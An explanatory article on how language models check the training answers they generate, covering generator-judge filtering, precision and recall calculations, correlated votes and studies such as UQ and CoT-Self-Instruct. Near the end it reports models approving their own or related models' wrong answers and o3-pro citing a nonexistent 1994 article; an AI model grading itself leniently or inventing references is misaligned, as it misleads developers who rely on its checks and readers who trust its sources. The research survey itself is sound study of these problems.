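# Using a language model's own critique to check the training answers it generates

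## How a model checks answers it wrote for training

In self-verification of training data, a language model judges whether answers it wrote are correct, and developers then train it further on the answers it approved. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. After initial training on general text, it learns much of its skill in subjects such as mathematics and programming from questions paired with good answers. People traditionally write or check those answers. With self-verification, the model does both, which makes training data cheap and plentiful but removes the outside check on its quality.

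The model acts as the generator when it writes questions or answers and as the judge when it checks them. Because both roles use the same learned parameters, a misconception that leads the generator to a wrong answer may also lead the judge to approve it. The method's value depends on how often this happens.

### Labels and what they cost

A label is the answer that a training procedure treats as correct for a given question. The simplest procedure is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to imitate chosen example answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the labelled answer to each question more probable. It does this even when the label is wrong, so training a model on incorrect arithmetic makes it more likely to produce incorrect arithmetic. Ideally, developers would take their labels from ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the model, such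 as those in an exam's answer key. Many useful questions have no answer key, so someone has to work the answer out.

Hiring experts to check answers is expensive. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If a physicist at $170 an hour needed half an hour to check one answer, 1,000 answers would cost $85,000. Training sets can be much larger. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) starts from more than 53,000 questions in mathematics alone.

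To reduce the human effort needed, developers can collect a limited number of human judgments and train a separate model to predict them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that this can still be prohibitively expensive and may offer little signal in fields where models already outperform people. Developers can also get labels from a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model doesn't have that option and is left with the model's own judgment.

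When a model outperforms its human graders, paying for more of their time does not solve the problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. For example, a model might flag a suspect step in a long proof, and a human reviewer would decide whether it holds. Self-verification for training goes further because no person judges each answer. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, list reduced human oversight among the risks of models that criticise and improve themselves.

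### Generate, check, filter, train

Song and colleagues describe most self-improvement methods as variations on one loop:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. The judge receives the question together with one of the answers and assesses it.
3. A program keeps the answers that the judge approved and discards the others.
4. Developers train the model on what remains. The updated model can then start the loop again.

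An answer that passes the filter becomes a pseudo-label, a model-generated label used as ground truth in training. The questions may come from an existing collection, or the model may write them too. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) notes that removing human supervision also removes quality assurance, because the model can generate ill-posed questions as well as incorrect answers, and training on either propagates the errors.

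The judge alone determines which answers count as good, and training can use its judgments in two ways. Suppose the generator wrote ten answers to a question and the judge approved six. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the six and ignores the other four. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, can use all ten, with the judge's verdict or score as the reward. In Song and colleagues' version, training maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the previous model. The ideal result multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to one. A small β pushes the model strongly towards the highest-scoring answers, and a large β leaves it almost unchanged.

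The hope behind the loop is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm that no number repeats in a row, column or block of a completed sudoku grid, while filling the grid may take a long search. The same advantage may not exist for a trivia question, because a model that lacks the fact is no better placed to judge an answer than to generate one. Luo and colleagues raise a more general doubt, taken from earlier work, that a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced the faulty answer. The randomness in the generation step partly addresses this doubt. A model that reaches the right result in six attempts out of ten evidently has some of the knowledge it needs, and it may use that knowledge more reliably when judging a complete answer than when generating one. Song and colleagues make such variation a condition of improvement. If the generator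 always returned its most likely answer, the filter would have nothing to choose between.

### Asking the model for a verdict

The model checks an answer by generating text, and what it writes depends on how the request is worded. Suppose the question is what an $80 coat costs after a shop lowers the price by 25 per cent and then raises the new price by 25 per cent. The correct answer is $75, because the cut takes off $20, leaving $60, and the rise adds a quarter of $60, which is $15. Suppose the generator instead wrote "$80, because the two changes cancel out". The table gives four ways of having the model check that answer, with invented outputs.

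| Type of check | What the prompt requests | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | One word, "Correct" or "Incorrect" | Incorrect |
| Written critique | An explanation of any flaw, then a verdict | The rise applies to $60, not $80. It adds $15, so the coat costs $75. Incorrect. |
| Numerical score | A number from 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Repeated vote | A one-word verdict, requested three times | Incorrect, Incorrect, Correct |

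A direct verdict takes the least computation. It can also provide more information than the verdict word alone, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. Song and colleagues use the probability of "Correct" as a continuous score, so a verdict with a 95 per cent probability counts for more than one with 55 per cent.

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, with or without a score. Luo and colleagues define the ability to critique as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", and call it self-critique when the model assesses its own output. Writing the reasons first lets the model redo the calculation before it gives a verdict, and gives others a text to examine. But the reasons can also be wrong. A judge with the same misconception as the generator might write that a cut and a rise of equal size cancel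 out, and approve the $80 answer.

Numerical scores usually come with a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. In one prompt, Song and colleagues instruct the judge to give a 1 if the final answer is wrong and a 10 if both the answer and its derivation are correct. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a scale from 1 to 20 on which 10 means borderline. They average all the scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, rather than taking the most likely one. A judge split evenly between 12 and 16 would return 14. Averaging helps to separate answers that would otherwise tie. Filtering answers by score requires a threshold, and raising it makes the filter stricter.

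In a repeated vote, the developer runs the same check several times and combines the verdicts. The wrong answer in the table failed two of its three checks, so it fails under both majority rule and unanimity. If the developer had run only one check, the answer could have passed, as it did on the third. Lee and Liang require unanimity, so one negative verdict keeps an answer out of the training set.

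Each of these checks is a separate request, so a model can contradict itself. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They also warn against reading too much into agreement. A judge that replied "correct" to everything would always agree with the generator and filter out nothing.

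### Precision, recall and the filter formula

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it approves that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it approves. A judge that approves everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only the generator's accuracy. A very strict judge may reach high precision but reject most of the correct answers, which leaves little to train on. *Verification Mirage* (2026) treats false acceptance, where the judge approves a wrong answer, as the main concern in self-verification. Rejecting a correct answer wastes the computation that produced it, while a false acceptance puts an error into the training set.

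Precision depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, a the chance that the judge approves a correct answer, and b the chance that it approves a wrong one. Out of all answers, a share pa is correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and approved. Dividing the correct approvals by all approvals gives

precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Recall equals a. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two approval rates to describe filters for model-written labels. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) lists verification among the important ways to select such data.

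Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 60 per cent are correct (p = 0.6), and the judge approves 90 per cent of the correct answers (a = 0.9) and 30 per cent of the wrong ones (b = 0.3). The judge then approves 540 of the 600 correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The training set holds these 660 answers, and its precision is 540 / 660, or 82 per cent, up from 60 per cent before the filter.

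The formula is easier to understand as odds. Before the check, there are 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one. The check multiplies that ratio by a/b, here 3, leaving 4.5. A filter therefore helps whenever a is larger than b, even if the judge makes many mistakes. Lee and Liang likewise allow the verifier to make mistakes as long as the accepted solutions are better training data than the unfiltered ones.

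The same judge can look good or bad depending on how hard the questions are. On harder questions, with p = 0.2, a judge with the same approval rates approves 180 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, a precision of 43 per cent. In practice b may rise as well, because errors on hard questions can be harder to spot.

The precision needed depends on what the model learns from the mixture. For an idealised problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on the filtered labels makes the best possible decisions if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below 1 / (1 + b/a). Above that limit, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. With the approval rates above, the limit is 75 per cent wrong labels. At the limit, precision falls to one half, so correct labels no longer outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A language model trains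 on limited data and can give far more than two answers to a question, so a precision just above one half is not a safe target for it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure the benefit of a check by the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when a verifier's judgments are used to select or weight them. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from generator f, and let f[w] be the same generator reweighted so that answers with better verdicts count for more. The gap is J(f[w]) − J(f). If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap in the 1,000-answer example above is about 22 percentage points, because the check raises the share of correct answers from 60 to 82 per cent.

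That subtraction is exact if all the questions are equally hard and the judge is equally reliable on each. Otherwise, the definition requires reweighting within each question and then averaging over questions, so that easy questions, which collect many approvals, don't dominate the result.

A generator that is right 99 per cent of the time can have a gap of at most one point, even with a perfect judge. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 22 points out of 40, or about 55 per cent. The gap is zero when the judge approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative when it approves wrong answers at a higher rate. The measured gap varies with the model and the task.

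The gap describes the selected answers, before any training. The trained model may improve by less than the gap because it imitates those answers imperfectly, or by more for reasons unrelated to the judge. Song and colleagues mention that when a test requires answers in a fixed format, fine-tuning can raise the score by teaching the format alone.

### Three approvals in place of one

The developer could raise precision by repeating the check, for example by running it three times on each of the 1,000 answers and keeping only those approved every time.

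If the judge's errors are independent across runs, a correct answer passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. About 437 correct answers and 11 wrong ones remain. Precision rises to about 98 per cent, but recall falls from 90 to 73 per cent.

Now suppose the judge approves the same 120 wrong answers on every run, because something about them misleads it each time, while its rejections of correct answers are still random errors. The extra runs then remove only correct answers, and precision falls to about 78 per cent, below the 82 per cent from a single check.

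| Rule | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 600 | 400 | 60% | 100% |
| One approval | 540 | 120 | 82% | 90% |
| Three approvals, independent errors | 437 | 11 | 98% | 73% |
| Three approvals, half of the false acceptances repeat | 437 | 62 | 88% | 73% |
| Three approvals, all false acceptances repeat | 437 | 120 | 78% | 73% |

In the row where half of the false acceptances repeat, 60 wrong answers pass every time and the other 340 pass only by chance. Those 60 make up almost all the remaining errors, so a fourth or fifth vote would do little except discard more correct answers. If all the judge's errors repeated exactly, including its rejections of correct answers, three runs would return the same verdicts as one, and precision would stay at 82 per cent.

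The case for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines panels of different language models whose errors are not independent, and uses a formula from survey statistics to calculate how much information is lost. If k votes have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Three votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and adding more votes can never bring the total above 2. Kohli concludes that unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be. Votes from one model with one prompt are even less likely to be independent, since they differ only through random sampling. Kwok and colleagues therefore use repetition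 to reduce random variation in scores, and split the assessment into several criteria to reduce bias from the prompt.

### Self-confirmation

Self-confirmation occurs when the judging model approves a wrong answer because it makes the same error as the generator. In the coat example, the generator gets $80 by assuming that equal percentages cancel. If the judge makes the same assumption, it also gets $80 and approves the answer. Asking the judge again does not help, because it will still make that assumption. A written critique may not help either, since the judge will explain the answer with the same reasoning that produced it.

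A false acceptance can have other causes. The judge may make a random error, which repeated votes correct well. An answer may contain a flaw so subtle that an unrelated judge would miss it too. The judge may also show self-preference, grading an answer more leniently because it wrote that answer. This could happen even when the judge would have solved the problem correctly from scratch. Distinguishing these causes requires experiments that compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers.

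Self-confirmation matters more in training than in a single conversation because the model trains on the answers it approves. Lee and Liang warn that a model may write incorrect solutions, judge them valid and then train on the flawed reasoning. If the 120 persistent errors in the example come from a handful of misconceptions, training on those errors makes the misconceptions more likely to appear in the next batch. The same training also updates the judge, which may then approve them even more readily. The approval rate would then rise while accuracy fell, and a developer would need ground truth for at least a sample of the answers to notice.

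## Checking generated questions along with their answers

When a model writes the questions as well as the answers, the filter has to judge each question and answer as a pair, whereas a filter for existing questions, such as the one in *Self-Verified Distillation*, judges only the answers. A generated question may be ambiguous, leave out a fact that the answer depends on, contradict itself, or be too easy to teach the model anything. A judge that concentrates on the answer can miss these faults. For example, the answer may be correct under one reading of an ambiguous question.

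### Scoring pairs built from web text

An early method, instruction backtranslation, takes its answers from people and leaves only the questions to the model. Web pages contain many passages that would make good answers to questions nobody wrote down. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained a model to write those questions, or more generally instructions, since many of them are requests. The method has four steps:

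1. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a language model on 3,200 human-written pairs to answer instructions, and another copy to work backwards from an answer to an instruction.
2. The backward copy writes an instruction for each of about 502,000 web passages.
3. The forward copy gives each pair a score from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the top-scored pairs together with the human-written ones. The improved model then scores all the pairs afresh, and they select and train once more.

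Li and colleagues call the scoring and selection self-curation. The prompt tells the model to give brief reasons before the score, so each check is a short critique. On the rubric, vague, off-topic or promotional text scores 1, a helpful passage that reads like a blog post scores 3, and a focused, expert answer that looks written for the instruction scores 5. No level mentions factual errors. The check mainly tests whether the instruction and the passage fit together and whether the passage sounds like an AI assistant. In the second round, 41,821 pairs, or 8 per cent, reached the top level.

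To measure how much this selection helped, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered pairs. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Training on more unfiltered pairs did not improve the answers, while training on more top-scored pairs improved them steadily. The top-scored pairs alone did no better than human-written ones, but the two together did much better than the human-written pairs alone.

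The selection helped even though the judge was unreliable. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated 20 per cent of them high quality. The table compares three judges against those labels.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Win rate after training on 100 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round model | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| Second-round model | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

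The second-round model approved about 42 of the 250 pairs, including 22 of the 50 good ones. Good pairs made up 20 per cent of the full set and 52 per cent of the approved pairs, though nearly half of the approvals were still mistakes. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences between the judges could be due to chance.

A higher win rate also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. One of the paper's examples of improved mathematical reasoning asks for the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a 3-mile course in 45 minutes. The correct answer is 8 miles per hour, but the model answered 4 before training on the selected pairs and 13.33 afterwards.

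How much filtering helps depends on what else the developer does to the pairs. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, had a separate chat model rewrite the web passages as better answers. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 51,200 pairs. Filtering alone gave a win rate of 87.4 per cent, rewriting alone 90.5 and both together 91.7. Rewriting can repair a poor answer that a filter could only discard, which may be why adding filtering to rewriting raised the win rate by just 1.2 points.

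### Scoring pairs the model wrote by itself

*I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not use human-written passages. Starting from 175 example tasks, a model from the Qwen-1.5 family writes 10,000 instructions and answers them. It then gives each pair two scores from 1 to 10, one for the quality of the answer and one for how well the answer follows the instruction. The researchers fine-tune the base model on the pairs that score above 8, and the resulting model generates the next batch.

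The two scores can differ widely. One generated instruction was to put parentheses around 5 + 3 * 2 so that it evaluates to 15. The answer, "(15.5 + 3) * 2", received 2 for quality but 9 for following the instruction, so a filter that used only the second score would have kept it. The instruction is also faulty, because parentheses can make that expression equal 11 or 16 but not 15. The more detailed scoring prompt lists unclear and ambiguous instructions as grounds for a low score, but not impossible ones.

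Liang and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. After three rounds, the model obeyed 54.1 per cent of the instructions when selection used both scores, 51.7 per cent with only the instruction-following score, 51.4 per cent with only the quality score, and 48.9 per cent with neither. After the first round, all four versions were within 0.6 points of each other, so the benefit of selection appeared only in later rounds.

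The largest model's performance peaked in the fifth round, and models with up to 14 billion parameters improved for only two rounds. Some abilities also got worse. The smallest model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 31.2 per cent before training to 12.5 per cent after three rounds. In the fourth round, the largest model's score for the second turn of a conversation dropped from 7.6 to 3.5 out of 10. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data, which contained only single exchanges. Filtering could not add longer conversations, because it only selects from the pairs that the generator writes.

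### Comparing two routes to the answer

A judge's score for a question and its answer is an opinion. When the question has a definite answer, a developer can instead have the model answer it twice, from different starting points, and compare the results. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison as a filter. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

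Yu and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-4B two example questions at a time from a set of 893. They prompted it to write a new question of similar difficulty with a single checkable answer, such as a number, and then to solve it step by step to produce a target answer. The model later answered the question K times, in separate requests that contained only the question. A program found the most common final answer and discarded the question and its target answer if the two answers differed. The researchers call this rule Answer-Consistency.

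An older method, self-consistency filtering, doesn't need a target. The model again answers the question K times, but the most common answer becomes the label. The program discards the question if that answer receives less than half of the votes. The votes all come from attempts at the same text, so a question will pass if its wording leads most attempts to the same wrong answer.

The target answer draws on extra information because the model produces it while constructing the question. A teacher who wants an equation with the solution x = 3 can start from the 3 and build the equation around it, which is easier than solving an unfamiliar equation. Similarly, the reasoning that leads to the target may include the intended reading of the question and values missing from the final text, while later attempts have only the text. A mismatch can mean that the text is faulty, that one of the two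 answers is wrong, or that the question is too hard for most attempts, so the rule discards some sound but difficult questions.

As with repeated votes, agreement is weaker evidence when the two answers share errors. A wrong answer passes only when both are wrong in the same way, which is rare if their errors are independent. Suppose they are independent, the target is right for 70 per cent of questions and the majority answer for 80 per cent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. The two then agree on the right answer for 56 per cent of questions and on a wrong one for 0.6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1), so about 99 per cent of the agreed answers are right.

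### A flawed question in both filters

Suppose the model plans a question about a rectangle with sides of 5 and 6. It calculates the area as 30 and the diagonal as √61, but miscalculates the perimeter as 20 instead of 22. The finished question reads: "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30. How long is its diagonal?" No such rectangle exists, because a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has an area of at most 25.

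The model now answers the bare question eight times. In two attempts, it concludes that the rectangle is impossible. In the other six, it uses a shortcut. The length and width add up to 10, so the square of the diagonal is 10² − 2 × 30 = 40, and the diagonal is √40, or about 6.3. This shortcut doesn't require finding the length and width, so it doesn't reveal the contradiction.

Self-consistency filtering keeps the question and labels it √40, because 75 per cent of the attempts agree on that answer. Answer-Consistency discards the pair because √40 doesn't match the target of √61, which is calculated from the sides of 5 and 6. Those sides appear only in the plan.

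If the model had picked the numbers 20 and 30 without a particular rectangle in mind, it might have found the target by the same shortcut. The pair would then have passed both filters with the answer √40, and the model's self-confirmation would have extended to the question as well as the answer.

### What the stricter filter gained

Yu and colleagues tested the filters by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the surviving pairs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the label. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests and one science test. In the last column, every training set has 893 pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the differences.

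| Filter | Pairs kept | Average score | Average score with 893 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1% | 52.7% or 53.1% |
| Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

Two tables in the paper give different scores for self-consistency with 893 pairs, so Answer-Consistency's advantage is either 1.1 or 1.5 points. Either is small for tests of this size, one of which has only 30 problems. With the full training sets, though, Answer-Consistency scored higher on all four tests. It is also stricter, discarding 41 per cent of the pairs compared with 19 per cent for self-consistency. A self-consistency threshold above one half might narrow the gap. The researchers infer the quality of the filtered pairs from these training results and do not report how many of the approved answers were correct.

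The rule also needs a well-reasoned target. When the model had to write the question and the target without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 pairs passed the filter. Training on those pairs gave an average of 45.1 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the unfiltered set.

Qwen3-4B wrote the training data, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which lacks Qwen3-4B's further training, learned from it. When the base model instead labelled the questions written by Qwen3-4B, the average score was only 42.5 per cent without a filter and 44.6 per cent with self-consistency. Much of the improvement in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the more capable Qwen3-4B.

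*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to questions that require searching through documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question from a set of source documents and answers it using those documents. It then answers the question again using 40 documents found by a simple keyword search. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers share enough words, which suggests that a search can find the necessary evidence.

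### Model-written tests for code

Programming allows a more direct check, because a computer can run the answer. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, it might check that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. If a model also writes the tests, the expected outputs may be wrong or the tests may miss important cases. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) use the term "verification ceiling" for the limit that such tests place on the quality and variety of the training data.

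In most of the experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, the solutions and the tests. The researchers then fine-tuned a different model with 7 billion parameters on 70,000 of the selected solutions and a fixed set of other data. They measured the share of benchmark problems it solved on the first attempt.

Weak tests let faulty programs through. The simplest prompt gave the test writer only the problem. A second prompt added a candidate solution, the existing tests, and an instruction to write new tests for unusual inputs. Filtering with these tests raised the trained model's score by 3 points. A third prompt, with an instruction to write tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail, raised the score by another point.

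Requiring two tests of the same kind per problem instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but with three or four the score fell. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, partly because of faults in the tests. Losing hard problems hurts performance. In a separate experiment, training on 40 per cent hard and 20 per cent easy problems gave a score 6 points higher than training with those proportions reversed, even though solutions had to pass only 60 per cent of their tests.

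Accepting solutions that passed 60 to 80 per cent of their tests generally gave better results than requiring them to pass every test. This works only if the tests are good. On one difficult benchmark, reducing the requirement from 100 to 70 per cent raised the score by about 1 point with the richer tests but lowered it by half a point with the simplest ones.

Human programmers reviewed the simplest tests for 300 Python problems. They judged only 21 per cent of the test sets correct and complete, and another 54 per cent correct but incomplete. Incomplete tests can accept wrong solutions. The filter also rejected correct solutions, as 49 per cent of those that failed the model's tests passed tests written by junior experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the verdicts from the model's tests and the experts' tests agreed at 0.07, compared with 0.77 for junior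 and senior experts' tests.

Even such imperfect tests carry some information. Gureja and colleagues trained one model on solutions that passed 85 per cent of their tests on average, and another on solutions to the same problems that passed 5 per cent. The first model scored 3 points higher.

They also replaced the tests with two other language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose a solution they judged correct without running it. Training on those choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the richer tests. Yet each model's selection overlapped with the test-based one by only about a third, so either method alone leaves out many programs that the other would accept.

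## How often an answer approved by the UQ validators is right

When a question has no answer key and the answer cannot be checked by running it on a computer, a model's judgment may be the only check available. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers approved this way are right. Their dataset, also called UQ (short for "unsolved questions"), contains 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, that had gone at least two years without an answer. The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions and used rules about age, views and votes to reduce them to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that were unclear or looked too easy, leaving 7,685, from which people chose the final 500. About 70 per cent concern mathematics or theoretical computer science. The others include requests to identify a half-remembered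 science-fiction story.

The researchers' checks, called validators, are meant to rule out wrong answers so that experts spend time only on promising ones. Training on unsolved questions requires the same kind of filter, and *Self-Verified Distillation* trains a model on answers that passed a similar series of checks.

### Three checks in sequence

The validator applies three checks in a fixed order, and an answer that fails one never reaches the next:

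1. **Cycle consistency.** A model reads only the answer and infers what the question was. The judge compares this question with the original and rejects the answer if it misses the main point.
2. **Fact and logic.** The judge looks for false facts, wrong calculations and faulty reasoning.
3. **Correctness.** The judge works out at least a partial solution of its own and compares the answer with it. The prompt sets a threshold of 95 per cent for acceptance and tells the judge to reject answers that are incomplete or merely state that the problem is open.

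Cycle consistency tests only whether an answer is relevant to the question. The wrong $80 answer to the coat question would probably pass, because the question is easy to infer from its reasoning. The second check is deliberately lenient. Its prompt includes the instruction "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements", so a claim that the judge can neither confirm nor refute tends to pass. The third check is the strictest, but it relies on the judge's own attempt at a question that nobody has solved.

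One question asks when and where the first overland road between Sweden and Finland was built. An answer described a route through the town of Tornio, developed during the 17th and 18th centuries. It passed the first two checks but failed the third because it gave no definite date and no sources. A human reviewer agreed with the judge's reasoning.

### Repetition, reflection and voting

A single verdict can be due to chance, so the researchers collected several in two ways. With repeated sampling, the judge assesses the answer afresh each time. With reflection, it receives its previous verdict and a prompt to think twice before confirming or changing it. The validator can then take a majority vote or require every verdict to be positive.

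The main validator uses OpenAI's o3 and accepts an answer only if it gets three positive verdicts on each of the three checks, nine in total. A more expensive version runs the whole pipeline with both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accepts an answer only if it passes with both models.

### A test with hidden ground truth

Grading a validator on unsolved questions requires experts, so Nie and colleagues tested theirs on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. The judges did not see the answer key. Five models supplied 100 answers each, so only about a fifth of the answers came from the judging model itself. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model checks other models' work.

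The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper. About 65 of the 500 answers were correct. Some results cover slightly fewer answers. For example, the results for the full o3 pipeline are consistent with 496 answers, 64 of them correct. The table omits results that imply a clearly different total or number of correct answers.

| Validator | Approved | Of those, right | Precision | Recall |
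|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 441 | 63 | 14% | 97% |
| o3-mini, full pipeline | 385 | 61 | 16% | 94% |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% |
| Five models, correctness check, unanimous | 84 | 21 | 25% | 32% |
| o3, correctness check with five reflections, unanimous | 98 | 28 | 29% | 43% |
| o3, full pipeline | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% |
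| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, full pipeline | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% |

When asked only whether an answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved 91 per cent of the correct answers and 89 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of right answers was therefore barely higher among those it approved (13.3 per cent) than among all answers (13.0 per cent). The best pipeline tripled the share of approved answers that were right, but it still approved more wrong answers than right ones and rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

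Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The best pipeline reached 85.4 per cent, but a validator that rejected every answer would have scored 87 per cent, because 435 of the 500 answers were wrong. The researchers also use accuracy to argue that checking is easier than answering. They report that o3 answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly but gave the correct verdict on 65 per cent of other models' answers. These two figures are not comparable, because a coin toss would get half the verdicts right, whereas guessing almost never produces the answer to an open-ended question.

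Repeating the correctness check helped less than it would have if the errors had been independent. o3-mini approved 82 per cent of the wrong answers on a single run. With independent errors, 37 per cent would have passed five runs in a row, but 76 per cent did. The stronger o3 rejected far more, but adding votes eventually removed too many correct answers. When the researchers raised the number of unanimous correctness verdicts required from three to five, the approved set shrank from 55 answers, 16 of them right, to 34 answers, 9 of them right, and precision fell from 29 to 26 per cent.

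### How difficulty changes precision

As the filter formula implies, these precision figures hold only for questions about as hard as those in the exam. The two-model pipeline approved about 25 per cent of correct answers and 5.5 per cent of wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 4.5. The table applies those approval rates to easier and harder sets of questions.

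| Share of answers correct before the check | Precision after the check |
|---|---|
| 60% | 87% |
| 13% (the exam sample) | 40% |
| 2% | 8% |

This validator could appear reliable when tested on ordinary homework problems, yet most of its approvals on research problems could be wrong, even if its approval rates stayed the same.

### Leniency towards a model's own answers

Nie and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing the share of each model's answers that a judge approved with the share that were correct. With simple prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers much more than those of other models. OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's. The effect was smaller with o3 than with the weaker o3-mini, but it didn't disappear.

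The full o3 pipeline removed most of the overrating, including the extra leniency towards other OpenAI models, but only 22 of the 71 answers it approved were correct. It also rejected 42 of the 64 correct answers among the 496 it judged. The 49 false acceptances and 42 mistaken rejections nearly cancelled out, so the number of approved answers was close to the number of correct ones. That may help a developer estimate a model's overall accuracy, but someone who trains on the approved answers still gets the 49 errors.

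Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this pattern across 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured verifier gain, which is the precision of the approved answers minus the generator's accuracy. By that measure, the plain Claude prompt in UQ gained 0.3 percentage points and the two-model pipeline gained 27. In their own tests, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from unrelated models.

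### What human reviewers found

Nie and colleagues then had eight models answer the 500 unsolved questions, and ran the o3 pipeline on the resulting 4,000 answers. It approved 193 answers to 144 different questions. Experts and some of the people who had asked the questions reviewed answers to 91 of the 144 questions, and found a correct answer for 10. Six of the 10 questions were in mathematics.

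| Model that wrote the answer | Approved by the pipeline | Reviewed by people | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o3 is the only model in the table that checked its own answers, and 1 of the 25 reviewed was correct. The numbers are too small to tell whether o3 judged its own answers more leniently.

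The pipeline approved 5 per cent of these answers, compared with 14 per cent on the exam, so it approved a smaller share of the wrong ones. But its precision was lower, probably because far fewer of the answers it checked were right.

Invented references were a common failure. In one approved answer about mathematical logic, o3-pro cited a 1994 journal article that does not exist. The judges could not search the web, so they could not look up citations. Another approved answer, by o4-mini, was a page-long explanation that nobody knows a faster way to solve the problem. The correctness prompt includes an explicit instruction to reject such answers.

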